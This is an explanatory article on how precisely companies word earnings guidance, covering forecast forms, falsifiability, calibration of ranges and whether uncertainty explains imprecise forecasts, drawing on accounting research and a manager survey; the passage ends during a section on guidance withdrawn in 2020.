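# Precision in Management Earnings Guidance and the Avoidance of Falsifiable Targets

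## What earnings guidance is and what forms it takes

Earnings guidance is a company's public forecast of its own future earnings, usually earnings per share for a coming quarter or year. Many listed companies publish it alongside their latest results. Managers choose how precise to be. They can give a single figure, a range, or only a minimum or maximum, describe the outlook in words, or give no guidance. Accounting researchers have studied this choice for decades, in large part because the company must later publish its actual earnings, which lets anyone check a numerical forecast. Organisations that announce other kinds of goals also choose how precisely to word them, often without that check. For example, several AI developers have published safety frameworks that describe how they will assess and limit severe risks from their most capable models, and an outsider may struggle to show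 that a developer missed a goal it set there.

Earnings per share is a company's profit for a period divided by the number of its shares. If an invented company, Larkfield Tools, has 100 million shares and earns $200 million in a year, its earnings per share are $2.00. Companies often report two versions. One follows the official accounting rules, known in the United States as GAAP. The other, which investors call "Street" or non-GAAP earnings, leaves out items that managers regard as unrepresentative, such as the cost of closing a factory. A useful forecast makes clear which version it refers to.

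Companies release their reported figures on a fixed timetable. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, has required quarterly filings since 1970, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *SEC proposes semiannual reporting option for public companies*. According to the National Law Review's *SEC Proposes Semi-Annual Reporting for Public Companies* (2026), a company files three quarterly reports a year on Form 10-Q and covers the fourth quarter in its annual report, Form 10-K. In May 2026 the SEC proposed letting companies report every six months. *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026), by the law firm A&O Shearman, still described the change as a proposal in late November and said the final rules on the agency's agenda were expected in early 2027. Even after that, Nasdaq-listed companies would have to keep publishing some quarterly figures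 for a while, because Nasdaq's own listing rules currently require them.

Between reports, analysts at banks and brokerages publish their own forecasts for the companies they follow. The average or median of these is the consensus, a rough measure of what investors expect. Suppose seven analysts follow Larkfield and their median forecast for the year is $2.05. If Larkfield's managers then forecast $2.00, the forecast surprise is minus five cents, and the share price will probably fall that day, months before the company reports its actual earnings.

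### Why guidance is voluntary, and what the law protects

No American rule requires a company to forecast its earnings. For a long time, the SEC prohibited companies from including earnings forecasts in their securities filings because it was concerned that the forecasts were not credible, according to *Management Earnings Forecasts and Other Forward-Looking Statements* (Bozanic, Roulstone and Van Buskirk, 2015).

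By 1979 the Securities and Exchange Commission wanted more forecasts, and it adopted a safe harbor, a rule that shields a company from liability for a wrong forecast if its managers made it in good faith and on a reasonable basis. Congress went further with the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995. Under the Act, investors who sue over a forward-looking statement generally lose if the company attached meaningful warnings about what could go wrong, or if they cannot prove that the speaker knew the statement was false.

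Regulation Fair Disclosure, in force since October 2000, governs who receives a forecast. Before it, a manager could privately guide a favoured analyst towards the right number. Now a company that gives material information to selected analysts or investors must also give it to the public. Private forecasts from before the rule left no public record, which complicates counts over time, because some of the later growth in guidance may be forecasts that companies would once have given privately.

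These measures protect forecasts and govern who receives them. They do not prescribe how precise a forecast has to be.

### The forms a forecast can take

Larkfield's managers privately expect about $2.00 a share next year. They could put that to the public in any of these ways, running from the most precise to the least:

| Form | What Larkfield might publish |
|---|---|
| Point forecast | "We expect earnings per share of $2.00." |
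| Narrow range | "We expect earnings per share between $1.95 and $2.05." |
| Wide range | "We expect earnings per share between $1.60 and $2.40." |
| Open-ended forecast | "We expect earnings per share of at least $1.80." |
| Qualitative forecast | "We expect earnings to improve next year." |
| No guidance | Nothing |

The two ranges have the same midpoint, but an investor learns much more from the narrow one. Precision is separate from accuracy. If Larkfield forecasts $2.00 and reports $1.40, its forecast was precise but badly inaccurate. A forecast of "between zero and four dollars" would almost certainly have been accurate, but too wide to be useful.

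Companies also mix the forms. The same press release may give a range for annual earnings, a single figure for spending on new equipment and a sentence of general optimism about demand.

### Two ways of studying the choice

Much of the evidence on how managers choose among these forms comes from two studies, one based on a large number of published forecasts and the other on questions put to the people who write them.

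*The Roles that Forecast Surprise and Forecast Error Play in Determining Management Forecast Precision* (Choi, Myers and colleagues, 2010) uses 16,872 annual earnings forecasts by 2,735 companies for 1995 to 2004. They come from an initial sample of 27,841 forecasts in First Call, a commercial database. More than half of the discarded forecasts were issued on days when a company forecast several periods at once, which makes it impossible to tell which forecast contained the surprise. Others lacked an analyst consensus or a reported result to compare them with.

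They measured precision in two ways. The simple score is 2 for a point forecast, 1 for a range and 0 for anything vaguer. Open-ended forecasts share the 0 with purely verbal ones, because the line between them depends on the reader: "we expect a loss" is either a ceiling of zero or a remark in words. The finer measure applies only to points and ranges:

precision = −(upper limit − lower limit) ÷ share price

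A point forecast scores zero, the maximum. If Larkfield's shares trade at $40, its narrow range scores −0.0025 and its wide range −0.02. Dividing by the share price makes scores comparable across companies with different share prices, since ten cents is a much larger fraction of a $4 share than of a $400 share.

Choi and colleagues then asked whether precision falls as the news in the forecast gets more surprising. They measured surprise in two ways, by the gap between the company's forecast and the analysts' median forecast, and by the share's abnormal return over the three days around the announcement. The abnormal return is the share's return minus what the market's movement would predict. Their regressions control for factors including the company's size, the number of analysts following it and the time left until the end of the year.

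With this many forecasts, the study can detect fairly weak patterns that smaller samples had missed. It cannot show why a particular manager chose a range, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that factors outside their models may influence the choice. They also cannot observe how unsure a manager felt, so they use the eventual gap between forecast and result as a stand-in. This measure cannot distinguish a manager who was confident and wrong from one who was unsure from the start. Every company in the sample issued a forecast, so the study cannot compare a vague forecast with no forecast at all, and statistical controls cannot fix this.

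*Corporate Managers' Perspectives on Forward-Looking Guidance* (Call, Hribar and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of managers at companies listed on American exchanges. In June 2021 the researchers emailed contacts at 3,606 companies and received 357 responses, a rate of 9.8%. Nearly two thirds of the respondents were investor relations officers and almost a quarter were chief financial officers. Nine respondents also gave interviews. Most questions used a scale from 0 to 6, and the results describe managers as "very much" concerned about something if they answered 5 or 6.

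A survey can reveal what no database records, especially what managers privately expect when they publish a range, but also what they think guidance is for. Among surveyed managers whose companies issue guidance, 80% very much anticipated that it would help them manage analysts' expectations, while fewer than 9% expected it to make financing cheaper. When asked what their guidance conveys, 95.2% said a forecast of what they expect to happen, and 4.8% called it aspirational. This matters for any comparison with other corporate goals, because a company that misses an aspirational goal can say it never promised to reach it.

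The survey's weak point is its skewed sample. Responding companies were larger than the rest, with an average market value of $1.8 billion against $1.0 billion, and were more likely to give guidance. Of the respondents, 83.5% said their company gives guidance or other forward-looking information, while I/B/E/S, another commercial database, recorded guidance in 2019 for only 30% of the wider population of companies. The skew explains only part of this gap, because I/B/E/S recorded guidance for just 58% of the respondents' own companies. The database misses some guidance, and the survey question was broad enough to include targets and general outlooks.

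Some of the most interesting answers also come from a fraction of the survey's respondents. Only 59 worked at companies that do not give guidance. Of the roughly 300 whose companies do, 46.3% forecast earnings per share, so about 140 managers were asked about earnings ranges. Call and colleagues add that managers may have wanted to present themselves well and may be wrong about the consequences of a miss. The timing could also matter, because the survey went out about 15 months into the COVID-19 pandemic.

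### From single figures to ranges

When the 1995 Act passed, policy makers mainly wanted more forward-looking information, but forecasts were also expected to grow more precise as managers gained experience. The amount of forward-looking information did increase. The counts from Choi and colleagues show whether forecasts also became more precise. Their "qualitative" column includes open-ended forecasts.

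| Year | Forecasts in sample | Point (%) | Range (%) | Qualitative (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 235 | 49.4 | 42.1 | 8.5 |
| 1996 | 310 | 42.3 | 41.0 | 16.8 |
| 1997 | 476 | 46.6 | 30.0 | 23.3 |
| 1998 | 833 | 44.5 | 29.7 | 25.8 |
| 1999 | 1,038 | 32.8 | 31.2 | 36.0 |
| 2000 | 1,124 | 34.0 | 39.3 | 26.7 |
| 2001 | 2,428 | 22.5 | 66.1 | 11.4 |
| 2002 | 3,091 | 20.0 | 72.8 | 7.2 |
| 2003 | 3,391 | 15.8 | 77.4 | 6.8 |
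| 2004 | 3,946 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 6.0 |

(The published table prints 35.0 for point forecasts in 2000; its own counts give 34.0.)

Over the decade, the share of point forecasts fell from 49.4% to 11.7%, while the share of ranges rose from 42.1% to 82.3%. But until 1998 ranges were also losing share, while the vaguest form of guidance gained, peaking at 36.0% in 1999. The shift to ranges came after that, with the biggest jump between 2000 and 2001.

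Percentages can mislead here because the sample grew almost seventeenfold. The yearly number of point forecasts rose from 116 to 462, while the number of ranges rose from 99 to 3,246. For most of the period, the shift came more from the many additional forecasts, most of them ranges, than from managers abandoning single figures. Apart from a small dip in 1999, the number of point forecasts fell only after 2002. Some companies did switch between forms. Of the 379 companies with exactly two forecasts in the sample, 174 used a different form the second time.

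The jump in 2001 came straight after Regulation Fair Disclosure took effect, and Choi and colleagues find that forecasts were less precise after the rule than before it, even after controlling for the other factors they measured. This comparison cannot separate the rule's effect from that of anything else that changed around the same time, so it does not show that managers hedge more when speaking to everyone. Choi and colleagues also find lower precision after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened corporate accounting rules following a series of frauds. Forecasts have not always become vaguer over time, since an earlier study by Bamber and Cheon, covering 1981 to 1991 and probably larger companies, found that precision was increasing.

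The near-disappearance of verbal forecasts is more doubtful, because databases capture numbers more reliably than sentences. Bozanic and colleagues used a keyword search to find forward-looking statements in quarterly earnings announcements from 2004 to 2014. The average announcement had about 4.5 such statements without a number for every one with a number. Three quarters of the announcements contained at least five forward-looking sentences, yet I/B/E/S recorded an earnings forecast for only 37%. Many of those sentences concern sales, new stores or products and would not count as earnings guidance under any definition. Still, the 6% in the last row of the table is better read as the share of vague forecasts among those First Call captured than among all those managers made.

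Ranges appear to have remained the most common form of guidance. Call and colleagues cite a 2023 working paper by Lu and Skinner, which estimates that roughly 80% of companies issuing guidance now use a range. That figure counts companies, while the earlier ones count forecasts, so it can be compared only roughly with the 2004 figure. The subject and horizon of guidance have changed more. In the 2021 survey, after a long move away from quarterly forecasts, 81.2% of guiding companies gave annual guidance and 43.6% gave quarterly guidance. The most common subject was sales, which 64.4% of guiding companies forecast.

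## When a forecast can be proved wrong

A forecast is falsifiable if an outsider can tell, by a known date, whether the company missed it. Most numerical earnings guidance is falsifiable because it combines four elements. The company names a measure, such as GAAP earnings per share. It names a period, and because listed companies report on a timetable, readers know roughly when the result will come out. It sets a bound that the result must not fall below or rise above. Finally, it has to publish the result, calculated under rules that existed before anyone knew the outcome.

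Outsiders can prove a forecast wrong only if it sets a bound, gives a date, and concerns results they can see. "We will earn $1.10 a share" gives no year, so the company can always say that the year has not arrived. "Solid earnings in 2027" has a date but no bound. A private company can give its staff a figure and a deadline, but outsiders who never see its accounts cannot check the forecast.

A forecast can set a bound without stating a number. "We expect earnings to improve next year" is vague, but anyone can compare next year's earnings with this year's, and the forecast is wrong if they haven't risen.

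Falsifiability also differs from accuracy. Suppose a company forecasts earnings of $0.90 to $1.10 a share and reports $1.09. The forecast held, although the result was nine cents from the middle of the range. If the company had instead forecast exactly $1.00 and reported $1.02, it would have missed, even though that forecast was far more accurate. Bias differs from both because it shows up only over many forecasts. If the company reports earnings above the top of its range year after year, each forecast is a miss, and together they show a downward bias.

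A missed forecast is not necessarily bad news, either. In *Don’t Get to the Point. Overprecision in Management Capital Expenditure Forecasts*, Davidson, Du Pon and Ramasubramanian studied companies' forecasts of their own spending on buildings and equipment, partly because overspending or underspending is neither good nor bad in itself. A company that drops a poor project will spend less than it forecast, and its shareholders may be glad.

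### A worked example

Suppose that Marlow's earnings per share for the coming year follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a mean of $1.00 and a standard deviation of $0.10. The standard deviation measures spread, and about two thirds of outcomes on a bell curve lie within one standard deviation of the mean. The chance that a range from L to U will contain the result is:

P = Φ((U − 1.00) ÷ 0.10) − Φ((L − 1.00) ÷ 0.10)

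Here Φ(z) is the proportion of the curve below a point z standard deviations from the mean. For a range of $0.95 to $1.05, the proportion inside the range is Φ(0.5) − Φ(−0.5) = 0.69 − 0.31, or 38%.

| Marlow's forecast | Chance of being right | Chance of a shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| "$1.00", to the nearest cent | 4% | 48% |
| "$0.95 to $1.05" | 38% | 31% |
| "$0.90 to $1.10" | 68% | 16% |
| "At least $0.90" | 84% | 16% |
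| "Solid earnings" | Undefined | Undefined |

Marlow's managers have the same information in every row, so their chance of being right rises from 4% to 84% only because the wording of the forecast changes. The point forecast will almost certainly be wrong by at least a cent, so a reader will want to know how far off it was.

The last column matters because managers may not mind beating their forecasts. For managers who worry only about a shortfall, "$0.90 to $1.10" and "at least $0.90" carry the same risk, because the upper figure only makes it possible for earnings to come in above the forecast range.

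"Solid earnings" has no entry because the phrase does not specify which earnings would count as solid. Giving it a 100% chance of being right would be a mistake. If Marlow earned $0.85, its managers could call that solid, a disappointed investor could disagree, and neither could prove the other wrong.

The example simplifies in two ways. It takes the ends of each range literally, and allowing for rounding to the nearest cent would add two to four percentage points to the chance that earnings fall within a range. More seriously, real earnings do not follow a bell curve. *You have a point* (Dichev, Huang and colleagues, 2023) notes that earnings distributions typically have heavy tails and are skewed to the left, so extreme results, especially very bad ones, occur more often than a bell curve implies. This matters most for wide ranges, which look safest in the example's calculation.

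### What precision scores leave out

Researchers comparing thousands of forecasts cannot work out these probabilities for each one, because they do not know what the managers privately expected. They score the wording instead, as Choi and colleagues did with their ordered scale and their measure of width relative to share price. The correlation between the two scores was only 0.34 (1 would be a perfect linear relationship), which is lower than one might expect.

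The ordered scale ignores width. Marlow forecasts of $0.90 to $1.10 and $0.50 to $1.50 both score 1. The scale also puts "at least $0.90" in the same class as "solid earnings", although only the first can be proved wrong. Choi and colleagues report similar results when they keep the two kinds of forecast separate, so combining them probably did little to distort their conclusions. It would seriously distort a study of whether companies avoid forecasts that can be proved wrong.

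Dividing width by share price fixes the first problem but creates others. Open-ended and verbal forecasts have no width, so the measure excludes them. Choi and colleagues lost 2,041 of their 16,872 forecasts this way. A researcher who used only this measure could not detect companies switching from ranges to verbal forecasts. The score can also change when the share price changes but the forecast does not. If Marlow's shares trade at $20, its range of $0.90 to $1.10 scores −0.01, and if the price halves, the same range scores −0.02.

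Neither score accounts for how predictable the business is. A 20-cent range might be narrow for a gold miner but wide for a water utility. Companies could solve this by saying how sure they are, but they usually publish only the two ends of the range. Hribar, Huseman and Melessa (2016), in *Implied Confidence in Management Range Forecasts*, argue that width alone therefore need not reveal how uncertain a manager is. Two managers could give the same range when one is 90% sure that earnings will fall within it and the other thinks that only more likely than not.

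Hribar and colleagues built a measure of the confidence level that each range implies. It predicted whether actual earnings would fall within the range better than either the range's width or the disagreement among analysts. Wider ranges contained actual earnings more often, but after controlling for implied confidence, Hribar and colleagues found that wider ranges contained them less often. This makes sense if, among managers aiming for the same level of confidence, those who choose wider ranges have earnings that are harder to forecast.

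Even a narrow range can tell investors little if it repeats what they already believe. *Range has it*, an article in the Review of Accounting Studies, measures how far a company's range overlaps with analysts' existing estimates. Ranges with little overlap moved share prices more and were more accurate. The ordered scale and the width measure would both miss this overlap because they use only the company's forecast.

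### Hard cases

Marlow's very wide forecast of $0.50 to $1.50 is falsifiable because it has a measure, a period, two bounds and a published outcome. On the bell curve above, however, the chance of missing it is less than one in a million. Even allowing for heavier tails, Marlow would deserve little credit for getting it right, and Davidson and colleagues make the same point about broad targets in general. Readers therefore need to know how likely a forecast was to fail, as well as whether it could, and they can judge this by comparing the width of the range with the uncertainty of the business.

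Companies do not seem to widen their guidance ranges much, even when they have a good excuse. Call and colleagues asked managers what they had done with their existing guidance in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. Only 6.1% had widened a range, while 44.1% had withdrawn guidance.

Even a precise forecast can be hard to prove wrong if the company can redefine the measure. Suppose Marlow forecasts adjusted earnings of exactly $1.00 a share. Its GAAP earnings come to $0.93, and it reaches $1.00 by excluding seven cents for the cost of closing a mill. If Marlow had said in advance that it would exclude closure costs, the forecast was right. If it added the exclusion afterwards, it missed, but a reader who sees only the headline figure will not know.

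In the survey by Call and colleagues, 39.6% of guiding companies forecast non-GAAP earnings per share and 25.8% forecast the GAAP figure, with 19.1% doing both. So more than two in five of the companies that forecast earnings did so only on the non-GAAP basis. American companies still have to publish GAAP earnings, so a careful outsider can check what they left out, though this takes more work than comparing two numbers.

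GAAP earnings involve judgement too, for example about how many customers will fail to pay. In a University of Iowa article, Hribar suggests that pressure to meet their own forecasts could lead chief executives to manage earnings, which means using that judgement to reach a chosen figure. In a survey by Call and colleagues, only 5.5% of managers at companies that issue guidance were very much concerned about it leading to such reporting decisions, although few managers would probably volunteer that they manage earnings.

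Suppose Marlow starts the year by forecasting earnings of $0.90 to $1.10 per share, cuts the range to $0.70 to $0.80 in September, and reports $0.75. It missed its first forecast and met its second, and both results are easy to check as long as the first forecast remains on record. Revising is a problem only if people judge the company by its latest forecast alone, because a company that revises late enough can nearly always be right.

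Managers seem to give their latest guidance more weight than earlier guidance. When Call and colleagues asked them which benchmarks mattered for quarterly earnings, 78.7% said meeting their most recent guidance was very important, compared with 66.4% for the guidance they gave at the start of the quarter. One manager described how, with an internal budget of $3.00 a share, they would start with guidance of $2.90, raise it a little each quarter to reach $2.97 by the last one, and then beat it by three cents.

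A manager who learns something in September ought to tell investors, so not every revision is evasive. Davidson and colleagues interpret frequent revisions of spending forecasts as a sign that managers are learning. They found more revisions among companies that gave narrower ranges, but markedly fewer among those that gave a single figure. It makes sense for outsiders to keep both the original and revised forecasts, and to judge the company's foresight by the original.

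### How often companies miss their ranges

By that standard, companies miss most of their ranges. Call and colleagues asked managers how likely their reported earnings were to fall within the range they issued at the start of the period. The 126 who answered put the chance at 78.5% on average. But earnings had landed inside the initial range in only 31.2% of the same companies' past forecasts in I/B/E/S. The rate was 35% for quarterly forecasts and 21% for annual ones.

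A forecaster is well calibrated if the results match the stated confidence, so that ranges given with 80% confidence contain the result about 80% of the time. A single miss can't show whether a manager is well calibrated, because even a perfectly calibrated manager will miss one such range in five. A gap between 78.5% and 31.2% across many companies is much harder to attribute to chance. On Marlow's bell curve, a range centred on the mean contains the result 31% of the time if it is about 8 cents wide, and 78.5% of the time if it is about 25 cents wide.

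The breakdown by confidence is more revealing than the averages. It covers the four years before the survey and excludes managers who were less than 70% confident, since there were few.

| Stated confidence | Share of managers (%) | Result above range (%) | Within range (%) | Below range (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12.7 | 56.3 | 31.2 | 12.4 |
| 90% | 31.0 | 58.8 | 21.1 | 20.1 |
| 80% | 32.5 | 55.2 | 28.6 | 16.2 |
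| 70% | 11.9 | 43.7 | 40.2 | 16.1 |

Companies with more confident managers did not have better records. The companies whose managers were 70% sure had the best record, but that group included only about 15 managers.

Most of the misses were also above the range. Weighted by group size, results reached at least the bottom of the range about 83% of the time, while these managers' average confidence was about 85%. The figures are close enough to suggest that many managers may have taken "within the range" to mean "not below it", which would be natural for people who set their ranges low to avoid a shortfall. If so, they knew their chances of a shortfall rather well. Call and colleagues conclude instead that managers overrate their ability to forecast, and the wording of the question supports that conclusion because it specified landing inside the range.

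Other evidence suggests that the ranges really are too narrow. Call and colleagues cite two earlier studies for a hit rate of about 30%. One is Jensen and Plumlee (2020), *Measuring News in Management Range Forecasts*. The other is a 2021 version of a working paper by Hribar and colleagues, since published as *Using Confidence Levels to Quantify the Uncertainty in Management Range Forecasts* (2025). Call and colleagues report that the 30% in that paper applies to forecasts issued more than 30 days before the end of the quarter, and that results were as likely to fall below the range as above it. Deliberately low ranges cannot explain that even split.

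Dichev and colleagues reached the same figure with a different method, estimating that a typical management range had only a 30% chance of containing the reported earnings. They trained a statistical model on company accounts and analysts' forecasts to estimate the full spread of possible earnings for each company and quarter. The model was well calibrated when tested on results from 2011 to 2021. For example, about 5% of results fell at or below its predicted 5th percentile.

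Overconfidence is one plausible reason managers give narrow ranges. The University of Iowa article describes a study of about 3,300 chief executives at more than 2,100 American companies. Hribar, a co-author of the study, says it points to executives who believe they can predict more precisely than they can. Managers may also narrow their ranges on purpose, because a narrow range looks expert, as Davidson and colleagues point out.

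A forecast range can be proved wrong. It is less likely to fail than a single figure from the same manager, but at the widths companies choose, earnings still fall outside it about two times in three, and anyone who kept the original forecast can see the miss.

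## How far uncertainty explains imprecise forecasts

A manager who gives a wide range may be unsure what the company will earn, in which case the vagueness is honest. Managers who know less should give less precise forecasts, and investors can then infer from the width of the range how much a manager knows.

Suppose Marlow's managers usually expect earnings of $1.00 a share with a standard deviation of $0.10, so a range of $0.90 to $1.10 has a 68% chance of containing the result. This year Marlow's largest customer is deciding whether to renew its contract, and the standard deviation rises to $0.30. If the managers keep the old range, its chance of containing the result drops to 26%. To keep the chance at 68%, they have to widen the range to $0.70 to $1.30. Investors who know that Marlow always aims for about 68% can infer from the wider range, for example, that the probability of earnings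 below $0.60 has risen from about three in 100,000 to 9%, although the midpoint has not moved.

Baginski, Conrad and Hassell (1993), in *The Effects of Management Forecast Precision on Equity Pricing*, treat ranges as managers' way of indicating how uncertain they are. They draw on the expectations adjustment hypothesis, an older theory that managers gain by raising or lowering investors' expectations to match their own. Managers with that aim have little reason to misstate their uncertainty. One manager interviewed by Call and colleagues similarly said that the market dislikes good surprises as well as bad ones.

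If uncertainty explains imprecise forecasts, they should become less precise when earnings are harder to predict. Whether the news is good or bad should make little difference to their precision.

### What managers could know in advance

Forecasting is harder a year before the accounts close than a month before, and harder in a volatile business than in a steady one. Baginski and Hassell (1997) tested similar ideas on 922 annual forecasts in *Determinants of Management Forecast Precision*. According to Choi and colleagues, Baginski and Hassell found that precision varied as expected with the time left in the year and with the number of analysts following the company, which they used as a sign of how much private information was available about it. They found no significant link between precision and whether the share price rose or fell on the news, which also fits the view that managers are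 imprecise because they are uncertain, not because they want to avoid falsifiable targets. But their sample was small, so they could easily have missed a modest link.

Choi and colleagues included the same factors in their much larger study. To capture volatility, they used the day-to-day variation in a company's share price that movements in the wider market did not explain. Their results depend on which aspect of precision they tested:

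| Factor | Choice among point, range and vaguer forms | Choice between point and range | Width, counting a point as zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| More time until year end | No clear link | Less precise | Less precise |
| More volatile share price | No clear link | No clear link | Less precise |
| More analysts following | More precise | No clear link | More precise |
| Larger company | No clear link | More precise | More precise |

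Forecast ranges are wider when they are issued earlier and when the company's share price is more volatile, as the uncertainty explanation predicts. For a company with a $40 share price, the estimates imply that a range issued a year before year end is about 8 cents wider than one issued a month before, and that a range from a company at the 95th percentile of volatility is about 10 cents wider than one from a company at the 5th. Some of the volatility effect could come from measuring width relative to share price, because a falling price makes the same range look wider and often comes with more volatility.

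Uncertainty explains the choice of forecast form less well. Volatility did not predict whether managers gave a point or a range, and if anything the estimate leaned towards more point forecasts at volatile companies. This result is fragile, because a simpler test that left out the size of the surprise in the forecast did link volatility to less precise forms.

The other two factors, analyst coverage and company size, can also be interpreted in more than one way. A company followed by many analysts may know more about its future, or it may face more people asking for a figure. Large companies may have smoother earnings, or they may care more about a reputation for clear disclosure.

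*Uncertainty of Firm Operating Environment and the Usefulness of Management Forward-Looking Information* also supports the main prediction that guidance becomes less precise as future earnings become less predictable. But it qualifies the claim that such guidance informs investors, because guidance became more useful to them only when the uncertainty was specific to the company. When the uncertainty came from the wider economy, analysts' information became more useful instead. This makes sense because Marlow's managers know more than outsiders about their largest customer, but probably not about next year's interest rates.

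Most of the variation in width remains unexplained. In the width tests by Choi and colleagues, all the factors combined, including the size and direction of the surprise, account for between 8% and 18% of the variation. Unmeasured uncertainty may explain much of the rest, but motives probably explain some, since *Managerial Incentives and Management Forecast Precision* reports that precision also varies with whether insiders are about to buy or sell shares.

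### Why the later error is a poor guide to earlier uncertainty

Choi and colleagues used forecast error, the gap between forecast and actual earnings, as a proxy for how unsure managers felt. They measured the error from the midpoint when the forecast was a range, and divided it by the share price.

A single forecast error is weak evidence of how unsure a manager was. Suppose Marlow's earnings have a standard deviation of $0.10, a rival Fenwick's have one of $0.20, and both companies forecast their mean exactly. If their earnings are independent and normally distributed, Marlow will have the larger error about 30% of the time, even though its earnings are less uncertain. Over thousands of forecasts, this randomness weakens a true link between error and forecast width but does not create a false one, so the real effect of uncertainty could be larger than the estimates suggest.

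Other problems do not average out. Managers who deliberately forecast low will show an error even if they knew the likely result. If they expect earnings near the top of their range, widening the range automatically puts the result further from the midpoint. Precision can also reduce the error itself, because a manager who has published a single figure has a reason to steer reported earnings towards it.

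Analyst disagreement avoids some of these problems because researchers can observe it before the result comes out. Choi and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.15 between this disagreement and the later error across 11,153 forecasts. They suggest that analysts and managers have different information. Their main results held when they used analyst disagreement in place of share-price volatility, but the low correlation means that analyst disagreement, the later error, or both are poor guides to how unsure managers felt.

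Uncertainty is also hard to separate from surprise. When Choi and colleagues controlled for how surprising the forecast was, whether error still predicted width depended on how they measured surprise. The table below converts their estimates into cents for a company with a $40 share price. It shows how much wider the forecast was for each additional 40 cents of error, which is slightly more than the median error in their sample.

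| How the test measured surprise | Extra width if earnings beat the forecast | Extra width if earnings fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Share-price reaction | 0.75 cents | 3.96 cents |
| Gap from analysts' median forecast | 0.01 cents | 2.03 cents |
| Left out | 0.75 cents | 3.96 cents |

Larger errors go with wider forecasts in both columns when surprise is measured by the share-price reaction. When surprise is measured against analysts' forecasts, the link disappears if earnings beat the forecast. If earnings fall short, the link roughly halves but remains statistically significant.

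The likely reason is that error and the analyst-based measure of surprise have a correlation of 0.75. Both are calculated from the company's own forecast, so one over-optimistic forecast can raise both. If Marlow forecasts $1.40 when analysts expect $1.05, and then earns $1.00, the surprise is 35 cents and the error is 40 cents. When two measures are this closely correlated, it is hard to tell from a regression which of them is associated with wider ranges.

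The share-price reaction has a correlation of only 0.08 with error, but it is not necessarily the better control, because share prices also move for other reasons. Choi and colleagues consider the gap from analysts' forecasts a cleaner measure of the news. The first and last rows of the table are almost identical, so controlling for the share-price reaction changed almost nothing. The apparent effect of error could therefore be due to surprise in both rows.

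To check whether the overlap had hidden the effect of error, Choi and colleagues ran the test in the last row, which leaves out any measure of surprise. The link between error and width came back, so the two are related. But this does not show that uncertainty matters separately from surprise, because when surprise is left out, the estimated effect of error can include the effect of surprise.

The overlap could also mean that uncertainty, the innocent explanation, accounts for more of the imprecision, including some that appears to come from surprising forecasts. When managers forecast earnings far from what analysts expect, something unusual has often happened to the business, and the managers may be less sure of the outcome themselves.

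Uncertainty alone less easily explains the difference between the two columns. Managers do not know in advance which way they will be wrong, so the direction of the error should not matter much. Forecasts that later proved too high were also about four to six cents wider, regardless of the size of the error. Choi and colleagues suggest that managers who see a shortfall as more likely widen their forecasts to reduce the risk of a lawsuit. The difference could also have an innocent explanation. Earnings have a longer tail of very bad results than of very good ones, so a large shortfall may be a better sign of an unpredictable business than a large gain, which could come from a deliberately low forecast.

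### When a single figure comes from an unsure manager

The evidence so far rests on the assumption that managers who give point forecasts are more certain than those who give ranges. Asay, Hribar and Quinto (2023) challenge this assumption in their working paper *The Superficial Precision of Point Forecasts*. They compared how often managers gave point forecasts with how much analysts disagreed about the company, and found a U-shaped relationship. Point forecasts were more common when analysts largely agreed or widely disagreed than when they disagreed moderately.

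If point forecasts come from both the most and the least certain managers, a test for a steady rise or fall in their use as volatility increases will show little. This could explain why Choi and colleagues found no clear link between volatility and the choice between a point and a range.

Asay and colleagues also showed sophisticated investors a hypothetical earnings announcement with a point and a range forecast. The investors overwhelmingly considered the range more informative and credible. In market data, share prices responded more strongly to ranges than to point forecasts.

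An unsure manager may give a single figure as a rough guess, much as someone who has no idea how long a job will take may say "an hour". A range takes more thought because the manager has to decide how bad and how good things could get. Managers may also use a point forecast to settle disagreement among analysts. One manager told Call and colleagues that the worst thing for a company is to have market expectations "all over the place". In that case the disagreement leads to the point forecast, and the manager may be quite sure of the figure. Researchers cannot tell these cases apart from analyst disagreement alone.

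Research on analysts makes the first possibility more believable. In *Overprecise forecasts*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2022) studied analysts' forecasts that had more decimal places than was usual for the same company and year, such as $2.013 where most analysts wrote $2.01. These forecasts were less accurate than the others, even after the researchers rounded off the extra digits. They were also more common among inexperienced analysts, making up 6.8% of forecasts by analysts with two years' experience and 1.2% of those by analysts with 23 years'. The result shows that precise forecasts can come from people who know less, though it may not apply to managers, who know their companies from the inside.

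Evidence on how investors respond to precise guidance is mixed. Baginski and colleagues found in 1993 that more precise forecasts had more effect on share prices, but Pownall, Wasley and Waymire found no stronger reaction to them in the same year. *Pseudo-precision?*, which examines precise forecasts as a way for managers to make a good impression, reports that investors generally respond favourably. In the survey by Asay and colleagues, investors judged point and range forecasts for the same hypothetical company. This is an advantage over market data, where the companies that choose point forecasts may differ from those that choose ranges.

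Point forecasts are still worded more precisely than ranges, and ranges more precisely than verbal forecasts, but the U-shape casts doubt on using that order to rank how much managers know. Both measures used by Choi and colleagues give every point forecast the top score, including any from managers who were guessing. This probably makes the link between uncertainty and imprecision look weaker than it is.

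Asay and colleagues suggest that investors learn more from a range than from a point. If so, the quality of information in guidance may have improved as managers moved from points to ranges, whereas Choi and colleagues worried that it may have declined.

Ranges are informative only if their width reflects real uncertainty. *Benefits of management disclosure precision on analysts' forecasts* (Ziebart and Chi, 2014) examined 3,584 annual and 10,287 quarterly forecasts from 2002 to 2007 and found that analysts disagreed more and made larger errors after wider ranges. That would happen if managers gave wide ranges when earnings were hard to predict, but also if wide ranges gave analysts little information.

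Managers may also misjudge how much they know. Bloom, Codreanu and Fletcher (2025), in *Rationalizing Firm Forecasts*, collected sales forecasts from more than 6,000 American firms over five years and gave the firms an incentive to forecast well. The forecasts were still too precise, especially at smaller firms. They were private, so a wish to look competent to investors cannot explain the result. Managers who underestimate their uncertainty will publish ranges that are too narrow, even if they are honest.

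### Why managers withdrew guidance in 2020

If managers widen their guidance ranges when they know less, many should have done so in the spring of 2020, when the COVID-19 pandemic made the uncertainty obvious.

Yet in the survey by Call and colleagues, only 6% of managers said they had widened a range in those months, while 44% had withdrawn guidance. 23% had cut it, 5% had raised it, 15% had reaffirmed it and 16% had said nothing. Managers could choose several answers, since a company might withdraw its earnings forecast and cut its sales forecast.

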